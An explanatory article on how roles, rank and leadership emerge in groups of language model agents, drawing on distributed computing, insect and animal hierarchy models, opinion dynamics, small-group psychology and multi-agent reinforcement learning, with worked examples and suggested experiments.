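# Emergent roles and leadership in groups of language model agents

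## Roles, leaders and groups of language model agents

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out tasks. It can run code, search files and send messages, and it keeps working until it finishes the task. When several agents work or talk together, they may take on different roles. For example, one may do most of the checking while another starts assigning tasks and the rest go along with it. Often a designer arranged these roles beforehand. An emergent role is one that an agent takes up through its interactions with the others, and keeps, without a designer assigning it. An emergent leader is an agent that others follow although nobody put it in charge. Researchers want to know whether such roles and leaders arise, what causes them, and how to detect them.

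The question has become practical because companies now run agents in large teams. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describe 1,000 agents at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The prompt made one agent the lead and 999 its helpers, and gave no other guidance on organising. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI goes further in *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, which advertises up to 300 agents at once with no predefined roles. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, had predicted that roles fixed in prompts would give way to models that learn to divide the work themselves. When designers specify less, agents do more of the organising, and the people responsible for a group may not know which agent is steering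 it. The introduction to Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) notes that groups of agents also reached the news through an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### What an agent is, and how two copies differ

The software developer Simon Willison gathered 211 definitions of "agent" before settling on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (Willison, 2025, *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*). LLM stands for large language model, and a tool is anything the model can ask to use, such as a command line or a search engine. In the loop, a surrounding program sends the model some text, and the model writes a reply. If the reply requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or the program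 reaches a limit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the surrounding program the harness and defines an agentic LLM as the model plus its harness.

Willison considered adding to his definition of an agent that a user sets the goal, but decided against it because in some systems another language model sets the goal and so directs the agent.

A model's context is the text it receives at each turn of the loop. It contains the agent's instructions, the conversation so far, tool results and anything the harness has fetched from storage. The model itself keeps no memory between turns, so all of an agent's information about its colleagues comes from its context or from what the model learned during training.

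Many groups of agents consist of copies of one model. These copies share everything that training produced, so only context and chance can make them differ. Chance enters when the model generates text. The model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program draws one token at random. The probability of drawing token *i* is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *z*ᵢ is the token's score and *T* is a setting called the temperature. At a low temperature, the top-scoring token is nearly always chosen. At a higher one, two copies with identical contexts will soon write different sentences. Each sentence then enters the context of whichever agents read it, so a difference that began by chance becomes a difference in the copies' contexts.

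Designers can also make the contexts differ from the start. One experiment in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) uses five agents that are identical except for the opinion each is initially given. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a persona, a memory and an underlying model. Members of a homogeneous group share the same model but can differ in persona and memory. A heterogeneous group mixes models, so its members may behave differently simply because developers trained their models differently.

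### How agents form a group

Someone has to decide which agents can read which messages. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes five common arrangements. In the most hierarchical, an agent called the orchestrator receives the task, splits it up, sends the pieces to worker agents and combines their results. Each worker has its own context and reports only to the orchestrator, so a discovery by one worker reaches another only if the orchestrator passes it on. The arrangement itself determines who directs whom. A looser version keeps the workers running from one assignment to the next, so they build up a history with their part of the job, which short-lived workers cannot do.

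In a shared chat, every agent reads every message and can answer any of them, so there is no central agent. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) put seven different models in a group chat and gave them a fictional project, usually planning a food delivery app. The standing instructions were two lines that gave each agent its own nickname and the nicknames of the others.

Agents can also coordinate through a shared forum or shared files, where each leaves messages or finished work for the others to find. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* documentation describes a commercial product in which named agents split a task and coordinate on a message board, and a verifier checks their work. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 copies of Claude coordinate through little more than a shared code repository. An agent claimed a task by writing a small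 text file with the task's name on it. If two agents claimed the same task, the repository rejected the second claim and that agent had to choose another. There was no orchestrator, and each new session began with an empty context, so an agent learned the state of the project by reading what earlier sessions had left.

One project can try several ways of organizing its agents. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes teams of agents at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. The agents at first had equal status and coordinated through a shared file. Cursor later divided them into planners that create tasks, workers that carry them out, and a judge that decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Mixed structures are also common. Anthropic's 1,000 agents had an appointed lead, but they also claimed tasks and shared notes in a database they could all access.

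How agents are connected determines what each one can see, but not which other agents influence it. Liu and colleagues distinguish exposure from realised influence. An agent can influence only those that receive its messages, but it may reach every agent without influencing any.

### Roles, influence and rank

An assigned role is one that a designer or a prompt gives to an agent. Carlini, for example, assigned one agent to merge duplicate code, another to work on the compiler's speed, and another to look after the documentation. An emergent role is a stable pattern of behaviour that an agent takes up through interaction, without being assigned it. Van Duijn and colleagues treat the contrast as a matter of degree, since even an open-ended simulation contains design choices that influence what happens. Each role in a group is best classified separately. In Anthropic's team, the lead had an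 assigned role, but the prompt did not distinguish among the 999 helpers, so any lasting difference among them would have had to come from another source, such as the lead's instructions.

Role differentiation is how much the members of a group consistently differ in behaviour. If one agent in a chat regularly raises objections and another regularly agrees, the group is differentiated, even though both are discussing the same thing. Specialisation is the narrower case in which members consistently do different parts of the work. Carlini's task files kept 16 agents on separate problems, but this was not specialisation, because an agent that had just repaired one part of the compiler had no priority for later work on that part.

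Some researchers use the word "role" more loosely. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) defines it as a function that the context of a task activates, and argues that an agent, unlike a human employee, can switch from architect to analyst without penalty. This definition is a reasonable way to describe what an agent is doing at a given moment, but it makes roles much easier to find because every agent with a task has one.

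Influence is how much one agent's messages or acts change what the others do. An agent can be influential without being right, and *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) sets out to measure influence with correctness removed as a factor, among unscripted agents that differ only in their underlying model. Deference is one route to influence: an agent adopts an answer or instruction because of who gave it or how many hold it, not because of the grounds for it. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) borrows a related distinction from social psychology, between informational influence, where the group's view serves as evidence, and normative pressure, where it pushes members to conform. Deference can occur in both. For example, an agent that adopts an answer shared by five others without checking it has deferred, perhaps sensibly if the five reached it separately. Deferring is much less sensible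 if four of them copied the first, but the agent may not be able to tell the difference from its context.

A coordinator is an agent that assigns tasks to other agents. A de facto leader is an agent whose direction others follow although no designer put it in charge. An agent can be one without being the other, since workers may ignore an appointed coordinator, and a worker may end up directing the others. A hierarchy is a lasting order in which some agents direct or prevail over others. Like a role, it can be assigned or emergent.

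### Three things that people call leadership

In a group of language model agents, "leader" can mean the agent that talks most, the agent that persuades the others, or the agent whose instructions the others carry out.

Four copies of one model, A, B, C and D, share a chat in which they must find out why a shop's web page loads slowly and fix it. Before the chat opens, A, C and D have each noted the database as the likely cause. A restates the task, lists possible database problems, and asks D to rebuild the database's index. D asks which page the complaint is about. B then posts measurements showing that the database responds in 20 milliseconds, while the product photographs take four seconds to arrive. A, C and D all drop the database theory, and D never starts on the index. C says it agrees, then in a second message tells A to compress the photographs, D to write a test that fails if the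 page is slow, and B to try the page on a phone. All three do so. B and D report their results, and A thanks everyone and posts a summary.

| Agent | Messages sent | Agents that changed their diagnosis because of it | Instructions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | gave none |
| C | 2 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| D | 3 | 0 | gave none |

A is the leader by message count. B changed every other agent's view but directed nobody, and C had the work done its way after contributing nothing to the diagnosis. Which agent counts as the leader depends on the measure, so a study that reports "leadership" without specifying which kind it measured could mean any of the three. El Kandoussi's codebook, for instance, attaches a flag called LEAD to individual messages. Because the flag describes what an agent wrote, it could mark A's request about the index as readily as C's three orders,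 and telling them apart requires checking what D did next.

The example also doesn't show whether any agent deferred to another. B gave a reason the others could check, so its influence looks like persuasion. C's plan may have succeeded because it was the obvious thing to do, or because C proposed it. Rerunning the chat with C's message under D's name would help separate these explanations.

### When a role counts as emergent

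C gave one set of orders in one short conversation, so it is not yet a de facto leader in any interesting sense. Before calling a role emergent, a researcher needs to establish that nobody assigned it, that it lasts, that it exceeds what chance would produce, and that it depends on the group.

Reading the prompts can partly establish whether anyone assigned a role. Anthropic's lead agent does not count as an emergent leader, because its instructions made it the lead. But a design can favour one agent without naming it as leader. An agent may set the agenda because it always speaks first, or because it has a grander name or an extra tool. El Kandoussi shuffled the order of the agents in one series of chats, which is a way to check for the effect of speaking first. Roles may also come from the models' training data, which includes many descriptions of committees, offices and villages. van Duijn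 and colleagues warn that when agents settle on a norm, it can be hard to know whether the norm arose between them or came from that data. A role that comes from training can still be unassigned, in that no designer gave it to this agent in this group, but it would be wrong to say that the agents invented it.

A role lasts if the agent keeps it over many exchanges, and preferably over more than one task. Whether a role lasts is separate from whether the same pattern appears when the experiment is repeated, and it is informative to consider both. Suppose a group of identical agents acquires a coordinator in every run. If the coordinator is a different agent each time, chance probably selected it early on and the group then kept it in the role. If it is always agent A, A's position in the group is worth checking, because the setup may have assigned A the role in a way that wasn't obvious.

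Chance alone can make identical agents look different. If four identical agents send twenty messages in total, and a fair draw decides who sends each one, each agent sends five on average. But in about two out of five such records, some agent sends eight or more. Someone who saw only that record might well conclude that the group had a dominant member. Researchers can check for this by comparing the real record with a null model, a version of the data in which the structure of interest has been scrambled, and measuring how often the scrambled version looks just as uneven.

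The last requirement rules out habits. A model that draws up a task list whenever it sees a project will also do so in a group, so the list is little evidence about the group. El Kandoussi therefore ran the agents alone, one per run, as well as together. This control is useful but limited, because a solitary agent has nobody to instruct or agree with, so some behaviours must disappear whatever their cause. A stricter version keeps the agent in a group and changes the other agents. If an agent with the same model and instructions coordinates in one group and takes orders in another, the role comes from the group.

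## Why identical agents might come to differ: models from theory

Computer scientists, biologists, economists and sociologists have built models in which members of a group start out alike but end up different, or in which one member becomes more important than the rest. These models describe processors, insects, hens or people, and language model agents meet only some of their assumptions.

### Breaking a tie between identical agents

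Suppose two copies of one model have to divide two jobs, testing and documentation, without talking first. If their contexts are identical and no randomness is involved, they will both choose the same job, however many times they try. Computer scientists met this problem when programming identical processors to choose a leader. In *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, Itai and Rodeh recount an argument by Dana Angluin about four such processors in a ring. All four run the same program, and each is always in the same state as the one opposite. If one makes itself leader, the one opposite does too, so the program either produces two leaders or never finishes.

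Identical agents can come to differ through either chance or a difference in context. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes how processors can do so by flipping coins, which may come up differently, or by having identities and a rule that the smallest one wins.

Choosing jobs at random works poorly if the agents get only one try. Two agents choosing between two jobs have four equally likely outcomes, and two of those split the jobs, so they succeed half the time. With *n* agents and *n* jobs there are *n*ⁿ outcomes, of which *n*! give every job to exactly one agent. The probability of success is therefore 24/256, or about 9%, for four agents and about 1 in 2,800 for ten.

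Retrying helps a great deal if every processor can see the result of each attempt. In Itai and Rodeh's simplest method, each of *n* processors volunteers to lead with probability 1/*n*. If exactly one volunteers, it becomes the leader. If several do, only they go on to the next round, and if none do, the round is repeated. With four processors, a round produces a single volunteer 42% of the time. Even a very large ring needs only about 2.44 rounds on average.

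Language model agents choose with some randomness whenever the temperature is above zero, but the odds aren't even. A model choosing between testing and documentation might pick testing nine times in ten, and two copies would then split the jobs only 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, found that higher temperatures helped groups in a guessing game where identical strategies fail. Itai and Rodeh also assume that each processor draws its random numbers independently. *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (2021) studies what happens when the draws are correlated. This could matter for agents too, because two copies that receive the same context and the same stream of random numbers will stay identical, like Angluin's processors.

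In practice, most groups of agents start with some asymmetry. El Kandoussi's agents had nicknames, and in Carlini's repository, ties went to the first agent to claim a task. In a group chat, one agent's message has to come first, and once the others have read "I'll take the tests", they are in a different situation from the sender. Swapping the names and running the group again would test whether agents use names to break ties. If they do, the job should follow the name.

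Symmetry breaking explains how identical agents come to take different jobs on one occasion. It doesn't explain why an agent would take the same job the next time, which is necessary for an emergent role because roles have to last.

### Thresholds that fall with practice

Biologists have a model of how ants and wasps settle into lasting jobs without a foreman. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg (1998) describe workers that differ in how strong a stimulus they need before they respond to a task. The stimulus might be the amount of hungry brood in the nest. If *s* is its strength and *θ* is a worker's threshold, the worker takes up the task with probability

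P = *s*² / (*s*² + *θ*²).

With *s* = 10, a worker whose threshold is 5 responds with probability 100/125 = 0.8, and one whose threshold is 20 responds with probability 100/500 = 0.2. The worker with the lower threshold does most of the work, and the other helps when the need becomes severe.

Models with fixed thresholds assume the differences that need explaining. In *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg therefore let thresholds change. A worker's threshold for a task falls while it performs the task and rises while it does something else. In their main example, the threshold fell ten times as fast as it rose, so a worker became more sensitive to any task that took up more than one-eleventh of its time. They simulated five workers with identical thresholds and two tasks, adding small random disturbances to represent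 slightly different local conditions. Three workers came to specialize in one task and two in the other.

Work reduces the stimulus, which can keep the workers from all specialising in the same thing. Once a few have become quick to respond, they keep the stimulus low, so it rarely reaches the others' thresholds, and those thresholds drift upward. But in simulations with 100 workers, where the rates of learning and forgetting added up to 11, workers came to differ only if the forgetting rate was between about 0.4 and 2. When forgetting was slower, they all became specialists, and when it was faster, none did.

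A language model's weights do not change while it works as an agent, so practice can affect it only through its context. An agent that has spent hours repairing tests, and still has the record in its context, may well be more willing to take on the next failing test. Anthropic's long-running workers keep such a record in context, but Carlini's agents mostly did not, because each session began with an empty context. Forgetting also works differently, since a harness may delete or summarise a long stretch of history all at once. The agents also need to see the stimulus themselves, for instance in a shared list of failing tests. If an orchestrator assigns the work, the agents' own thresholds hardly matter, because the orchestrator decides which agent responds.

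Swapping the histories of two specialised agents would test whether specialisation comes from practice. If it does, the specialities should move with the histories. If they stay put, a name, a persona or a tool is the more likely cause. A second experiment could check what a specialist does when its task no longer needs doing. The formula gives a probability of zero when *s* is zero, but an agent that merely continues the pattern in its context might keep writing tests that nobody needs.

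Theraulaz and colleagues propose removing the specialists and returning them later. In their simulation of 100 workers, the 50 that remained began to take over the missing specialists' task after about 1,700 time steps. They tended to keep doing it after the specialists returned only if the absence had lasted more than about 3,700 steps. If thresholds were fixed, there would be no length of absence after which the remaining workers kept the task. The experiment would be easy to run with agents, although the times would be different.

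Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor* that differences in threshold do not fully explain how social insects divide their work. A threshold model's good fit to one group of agents would therefore be weak evidence that thresholds caused the group's division of labor.

### Early wins and lasting rank

A division of labour can exist without anyone being in charge. To explain rank, biologists have looked at what happens after a fight. *Game theory in biology* defines a winner effect as an increase, after a win, in an animal's tendency to beat opponents it has not met before. A loser effect is the corresponding decrease after a loss. Both are common in animals, but not universal.

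*Phase diagram of a model of self-organizing hierarchies*, which Bonabeau and colleagues published in 1995, turns these effects into a model of a whole group. Lacasa and Luque (2005), in *Bonabeau hierarchy models revisited*, restate it. Every animal *i* has a status *h*ᵢ, which starts at zero. When *i* attacks *j*, it wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(*η*(*h*ⱼ − *h*ᵢ))),

where *η* sets how much status matters. The winner gains one point and the loser drops by *F*, which is at least one. At each time step everyone's status also shrinks towards zero by a fraction *μ*, which represents fading memory.

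With *η* and *F* both equal to 1, the first fight is a coin toss. The winner is then two points ahead, and its chance in an immediate rematch is 88%. Whether this lead grows or fades depends on how often the animals meet. Lacasa and Luque simplify the model by giving each animal a probability *ρ* of fighting at each step, and show that a large group stays equal as long as

*ρ* < 4*μ* / (*η*(1 − *μ*)(1 + *F*)).

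If status fades by 10% per step, a hierarchy develops only when animals fight more often than a limit of about 0.22. Below that limit, the effect of each fight fades before later fights can add to it. If status fades by more than a third per step, no hierarchy develops, however often the animals fight.

A similar process could affect how much each agent talks. Suppose two agents share a chat, and each agent's chance of sending the next message is proportional to the number it has already sent, with both credited with one message at the start. This rich-get-richer process is called Pólya's urn. After 20 more messages, every division of them, from 0–20 to 20–0, is equally likely. One agent therefore sends at least 16 of the 20 in 48% of chats, compared with about 1% if a fair coin decided each message. Neither agent had an advantage at the start, and another run would probably produce a different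 division.

For language model agents, a contest would be a disagreement, perhaps over whose plan to follow. Losing doesn't change an agent's weights, so the result can matter later only if it stays in some agent's context. An agent that starts every session afresh corresponds to *μ* = 1, which rules out a hierarchy. In a shared chat, unlike a series of private fights, everyone sees who gave way and may adjust. If the harness makes agents speak in rotation, no agent can build up a growing lead in messages, though its ideas could still receive a growing share of attention. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024), agents formed stable ranks that varied arbitrarily between runs, but each agent had its own network, which training could change.

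The main rival explanation is that rank reflects pre-existing differences. *Female Dominance over Males in Primates* calls this the prior attribute hypothesis and gives body mass, age and sex as examples. Copies of one model have the same weights, but differences in their names, personas or places in the speaking order could have the same effect.

Chase and Lindquist (2016), in *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies*, report a test of whether prior attributes determine rank. Researchers let pairs of cichlid fish establish which was dominant, separated them for two weeks so that they forgot each other, and reunited them. The same fish dominated in 94% of pairs. In groups of four, only 75% of the relationships stayed the same, and 73% of the groups formed a different hierarchy. The loser effect was also weaker in groups. Fish that had lost before lost again 87%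 of the time in isolated pairs, but only 59% of the time in groups of four, which was not significantly different from chance.

These results count against both explanations, at least for small groups of these fish, and are a reason not to test agents only in pairs. Chase and Lindquist put more weight on how relationships fit together. In the hens they studied, a loop in which A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A soon turned into a ranking, while rankings turned into loops much less often. They also give the probability that a set of random pairwise results forms a perfect ranking, which is *n*!/2^(*n*(*n*−1)/2). For four members it is 37.5%, so a perfect ranking in one group of four agents could easily arise by chance.

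The fish experiment is simpler with agents, because clearing their contexts guarantees that they forget earlier encounters. If the agents' ranking changes after a restart, the setup did not determine it. Researchers could then take an agent that had won several disagreements and move it, with its context intact, into a group that had never seen it. A winner effect should make it win more often there. If it succeeds only when the other agents can read about its earlier wins, they are deferring to its reputation.

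### Influence when agents average their opinions

Agents can also influence one another without any contest. In *Reaching a Consensus* (1974), the statistician Morris DeGroot described how a committee might come to agree on an estimate by pooling its members' opinions. Each member repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of everyone's, including its own, and the weights stay fixed. They form a matrix *W*, in which row *i* lists how much weight member *i* puts on each of the others. For three agents it could be:

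| | Weight on first | Weight on second | Weight on third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second agent | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Third agent | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the first agent starts with opinion 1 and the others with 0, they hold 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 after one round and 0.74, 0.65 and 0.65 after two. They eventually agree on about 0.714. The first agent's starting opinion therefore determines about 71% of the result, even though no row gives it authority over the others.

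In general, the agents' influences form a list *π* that adds up to 1 and satisfies *πW* = *π*. This list is the left eigenvector of *W* for the eigenvalue 1. The average opinion, weighted by these influences, stays the same from round to round, because *πWz* = *πz* for any opinions *z*. When everybody finally agrees, their shared opinion must equal this average. In the example, the first agent's influence *p* satisfies *p* = 0.8*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), so *p* = 5/7, and the others have 1/7 each. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) explains that an agent gains influence when others listen to it, especially if those others are influential themselves.

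Concentrated influence can make a group less accurate. Jackson and Golub (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, prove that the opinions in a growing society converge to the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero. If each of the three agents above began with an independent and equally noisy estimate, equal influence would reduce the variance of the error to 33% of one agent's. Influences of 5/7, 1/7 and 1/7 would reduce it only to 55%.

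*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) tested DeGroot's model on groups of 20 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash. Prompts specified how much weight each agent should give to its own previous opinion and to its neighbours' opinions. The agents discussed subjects such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds, and another language model scored their messages. The agents usually came close to agreement, at about the speed DeGroot's model predicts. But DeGroot's model was no better than guessing at predicting what they would agree on. It put the final opinions in the right category (for, neutral or against) 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Groups leaned against Bitcoin and towards veganism, and some that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin turned against it.

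DeGroot's model seems to leave out an opinion that all the copies share. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 30 agents from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families and compared several extensions of DeGroot's model. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, which adds a pull towards each agent's own starting opinion, barely improved the predictions. Adding a pull towards one fixed opinion, the same for every agent, cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. This pull may come partly from the prompts or the method of scoring messages, and not only from the language model itself.

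When all the agents are drawn towards the same opinion, the effect of any one agent's starting opinion fades. If the three agents above give 80% of their weight to the averaging and 20% to a common opinion *b*, their influence-weighted average moves a fifth of the way towards *b* in each round. After ten rounds only 11% of its original distance from *b* remains, and eventually everyone holds *b*, whatever opinion the first agent started with. Agreement among copies is therefore poor evidence that one of them led the others to it.

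*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* found that its agents largely followed the Friedkin–Johnsen model, but *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that this holds only for some model families. In others, opinions move outside their starting range, which averaging cannot produce. Agents that start between 0.2 and 0.6, for example, cannot reach 0.8 by averaging. Opinions that leave the range are therefore a useful sign that something besides mutual influence is affecting the agents. If opinions stay inside the range, a researcher can test for a strong shared pull by changing one agent's starting opinion and rerunning the group. In DeGroot's model, the final opinion should shift by the change multiplied by that agent's influence, whereas with a strong shared pull it should hardly shift.

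Probine and colleagues also checked whether particular agents had unusual influence, by estimating a separate weight for every connection in a fixed network. This improved predictions of new discussions little or not at all. But they fitted one set of weights to many runs, which would have averaged out the influence of an agent that became a leader by chance in a single run. DeGroot's fixed weights cannot represent that kind of leader either, because agents in his model never learn to trust one agent more than another.

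### How people come to lead a group

Around 1950, the social psychologist Robert Bales watched small groups discuss problems, sorted each remark into one of twelve categories, and asked the members to rate one another. The person credited with the best ideas was often not the best liked. Bales argued that pushing a task forward causes friction, which somebody else then has to smooth over, so a group tends to acquire a task leader and a separate social leader. Language model agents can write messages that do either job, but they may not need a separate peacemaker, since developers train most models to be polite and one agent could easily do both. To support Bales's explanation for these agents, a researcher would have to show that one agent becomes more conciliatory when another becomes more forceful, and does not simply write that way in every group.

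Expectation states theory, developed by the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues, explains how some people gain an early advantage in a group. Members form expectations about who will be good at the task, often from characteristics such as occupation or gender that may have little to do with it. Those expected to do well get more chances to speak, are judged more kindly and win more arguments, which seems to confirm the expectations. Language models learned from text full of such assumptions, so an agent named "senior architect" might benefit from them. Unlike a winner effect, this advantage should appear in the first exchange, before any agent has won anything. Researchers could test for it by giving a group the same message under two different names and comparing the responses.

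People who talk more in a leaderless group are more likely to be seen as its leader. According to the babble hypothesis, how much they say matters more than how good it is. In a human meeting, speaking time partly reflects confidence and other people's willingness to give way. An agent's share of the conversation may reflect only the harness's turn-taking rules and the underlying model's tendency to produce long replies. Even so, an agent that writes long messages might gain influence because they fill more of every agent's context. Researchers could test this by lengthening one agent's messages without adding content and checking whether the others follow it more often.

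## Roles and rank among agents trained by reinforcement learning

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents train together by trial and error, guided by rewards, so a role can become part of an agent's weights as well as its context. Most of this research uses games and simulations. The agents usually start with random weights, so they can't have copied their roles from human text.

### How joint training makes agents differ

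Each agent has a policy, a neural network that turns what the agent observes into probabilities for its possible actions. After each attempt at the task, a training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. On a cooperative task, all the agents usually receive the same reward, based on the team's performance, so the reward doesn't show which agents contributed.

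A shared reward can be enough to divide the work. Suppose two agents must each choose testing or documentation, and the team scores 1 if they choose different jobs and 0 otherwise. If the first picks testing with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, the expected reward is

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*).

Training moves each probability in the direction that raises this reward. Its slope is 1 − 2*q* with respect to *p* and 1 − 2*p* with respect to *q*, so any gap between the two probabilities grows in proportion to its size. If one agent starts at 51% testing and the other at 50%, they will end up doing different jobs.

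This can't happen if both agents use one network and observe the same things. Then *p* and *q* are the same number, the expected reward is 2*p*(1 − *p*), and training settles at *p* = 0.5, where the team fails half the time however long it trains. Sharing a network is still common because every agent's experience then improves the same weights. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, note that current methods commonly favour uniform behaviour, mainly for computational reasons.

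*Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) describes the usual remedy as adding a unique ID to each agent's input. In the example, the shared network could then learn to have agent 1 test and agent 2 write documentation. Training would link each ID to a job, so swapping the IDs would swap the jobs. *HyperMARL* (2024) uses a second network to turn each agent's ID into the weights of that agent's policy, so training can make the policies alike or different as the task requires.

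Designers can also directly control how differently agents behave. When Bettini and colleagues did this, the agents took on roles that improved team results, and diverse teams were better at finding solutions when rewards were rare.

Agents that share a network can also behave differently because they receive different observations. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment in which such agents, trained only on a team reward, developed a division of labour in hide-and-seek. Copies of a language model similarly share a network but can receive different inputs.

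### Training for roles: ROMA and its successors

*ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) made roles part of the training objective. Its agents share networks, but each agent also has a role, which is a list of three numbers. At each moment, an encoder network reads the agent's observation and outputs the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution, from which the program draws the role. A decoder network then turns the role into weights for that agent's policy. Agents with similar roles behave similarly and share what they learn.

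So far nothing requires the roles to correspond to different work. The full method therefore minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L_TD + *λ*_I L_I + *λ*_D L_D,

where *λ*_I = 0.0001 and *λ*_D = 0.01 set the importance of the last two.

The first loss teaches the agents to play the game. A mixing network combines their individual estimates into *Q*, an estimate of the team's total future reward, and the loss is the squared error in that estimate:

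L_TD = [*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]².

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s* and *a* are the current situation and the team's actions, and *s*′ and *a*′ are the next ones. The factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less.

The second loss makes roles recognisable from behaviour. Another network, *q*, guesses an agent's role from its history *τ*ᵢ, and the loss is the average of

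D_KL[*p*(*ρ*ᵢ | *o*ᵢ) ‖ *q*(*ρ*ᵢ | *τ*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ)],

which measures how far the encoder's distribution *p* is from the guess. A role that changes at every step is hard to guess from the agent's history, so this term favours stable roles.

The third loss encourages specialisation. It is the average of

‖*D*‖ − Σ min{*q*(*ρ*ᵢ | *τ*ⱼ, *o*ⱼ) + *d*ᵢⱼ, 1},

where the sum covers every pair of different agents, *d*ᵢⱼ estimates how differently agents *i* and *j* behave, and ‖*D*‖ is the overall size of those estimates. Both quantities inside the brackets are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. To lower the loss, either *i*'s role must fit *j*'s behaviour or the two must behave differently. Because ‖*D*‖ adds a cost for every difference, the team tends to develop a few distinct roles and not a separate one for every agent.

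Wang and colleagues tested the method on battles in the video game StarCraft II, where it outperformed every alternative they tried. On one very hard map, the same system without the second and third losses never won. The specialisation loss contributed more than the one that made roles recognisable.

These roles would less clearly count as emergent in a group of language model agents. The designers didn't assign the roles, but they trained the agents to have some. When ten identical soldiers fought eleven, their roles depended first on their positions and later on their remaining health, with the healthiest moving forward to draw fire. An agent's role could therefore change several times in one battle. On the very hard map, the roles came to match the unit types. The estimated difference in behaviour was about 0.96 between types and 0.08 within a type, but the types had different abilities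 from the start, and only one could heal the others.

Later methods defined roles differently, and *R3DM* (2025) describes several of them. RODE and SIRD give each role a subset of the possible actions, LDSA learns subtasks and assigns agents to them as the situation changes, and ACORM learns roles by contrasting patterns of behaviour. R3DM rewards agents when different roles lead to different expected future behaviour, whereas ROMA used past behaviour. *CORD* (2025) criticises ROMA and RODE for using roles only within a fixed team, and assigns roles in a way meant to work with unfamiliar teammates. *ExRole* (2026) applies role learning to language models. It finds recurring functions in records of earlier teamwork, then uses them to write instructions, assign credit to individual turns and choose which small sets of added weights to train.

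### A pecking order learned from scratch

ROMA's agents win or lose together, so none of them gains by outranking another. Rachum and colleagues instead gave each agent its own reward and trained the agents on the game of Chicken. Two agents each choose hawk (press a claim) or dove (yield). A hawk that meets a dove gets 5 and the dove gets −2. Two doves get 0 each, and two hawks get −10 each. Each agent does best by choosing the opposite of the other's choice, so the game has two stable outcomes, each favouring a different player.

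Each population had six agents, each with its own network. In every round, the program paired them at random and told each agent only its opponent's index number. An agent's aggressiveness towards an opponent is the share of their meetings in which it plays hawk. One agent dominates another if its aggressiveness is higher by more than 0.55. For example, if A plays hawk in 90% of its games against B, and B does so in 10%, the difference is 0.8 and A dominates B.

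Rachum and colleagues trained 300 populations and found 248 different hierarchies. Only 17 of these contained a loop like those Chase and Lindquist saw among hens. If each of the 15 relationships in a population were decided by a coin flip, only 2.2% of populations would form a perfect ranking. The agents may have formed rankings so often because each used one network against every opponent. Learning to play hawk against one opponent could make an agent more likely to play hawk against the others, which would resemble a winner effect.

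Chance seems to have determined which agent reached the top. Six agents can be ranked in 720 ways, and 300 populations with random rankings would be expected to produce about 245 different ones. Yet each population kept its hierarchy once it had formed. In preliminary runs with faster learning, hierarchies were less stable, and agents held a rank for a while before moving to another.

To test whether the agents needed to recognise each other, Rachum and colleagues sometimes replaced the opponent's index number with a random one. The more often they did this, the weaker the dominance relationships became. Language model agents in a group chat usually see one another's names, so they have the information that this kind of hierarchy requires. Hiding the names would be an easy way to test whether a hierarchy among them depends on recognition.

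The agents also enforced the hierarchy, though this did not require any of them to intend punishment. A subordinate loses 2 if it yields to a hawk and 10 if it rebels. Rebellion also makes the dominant agent lose 10, but it has learned to play hawk against that opponent and usually does so anyway.

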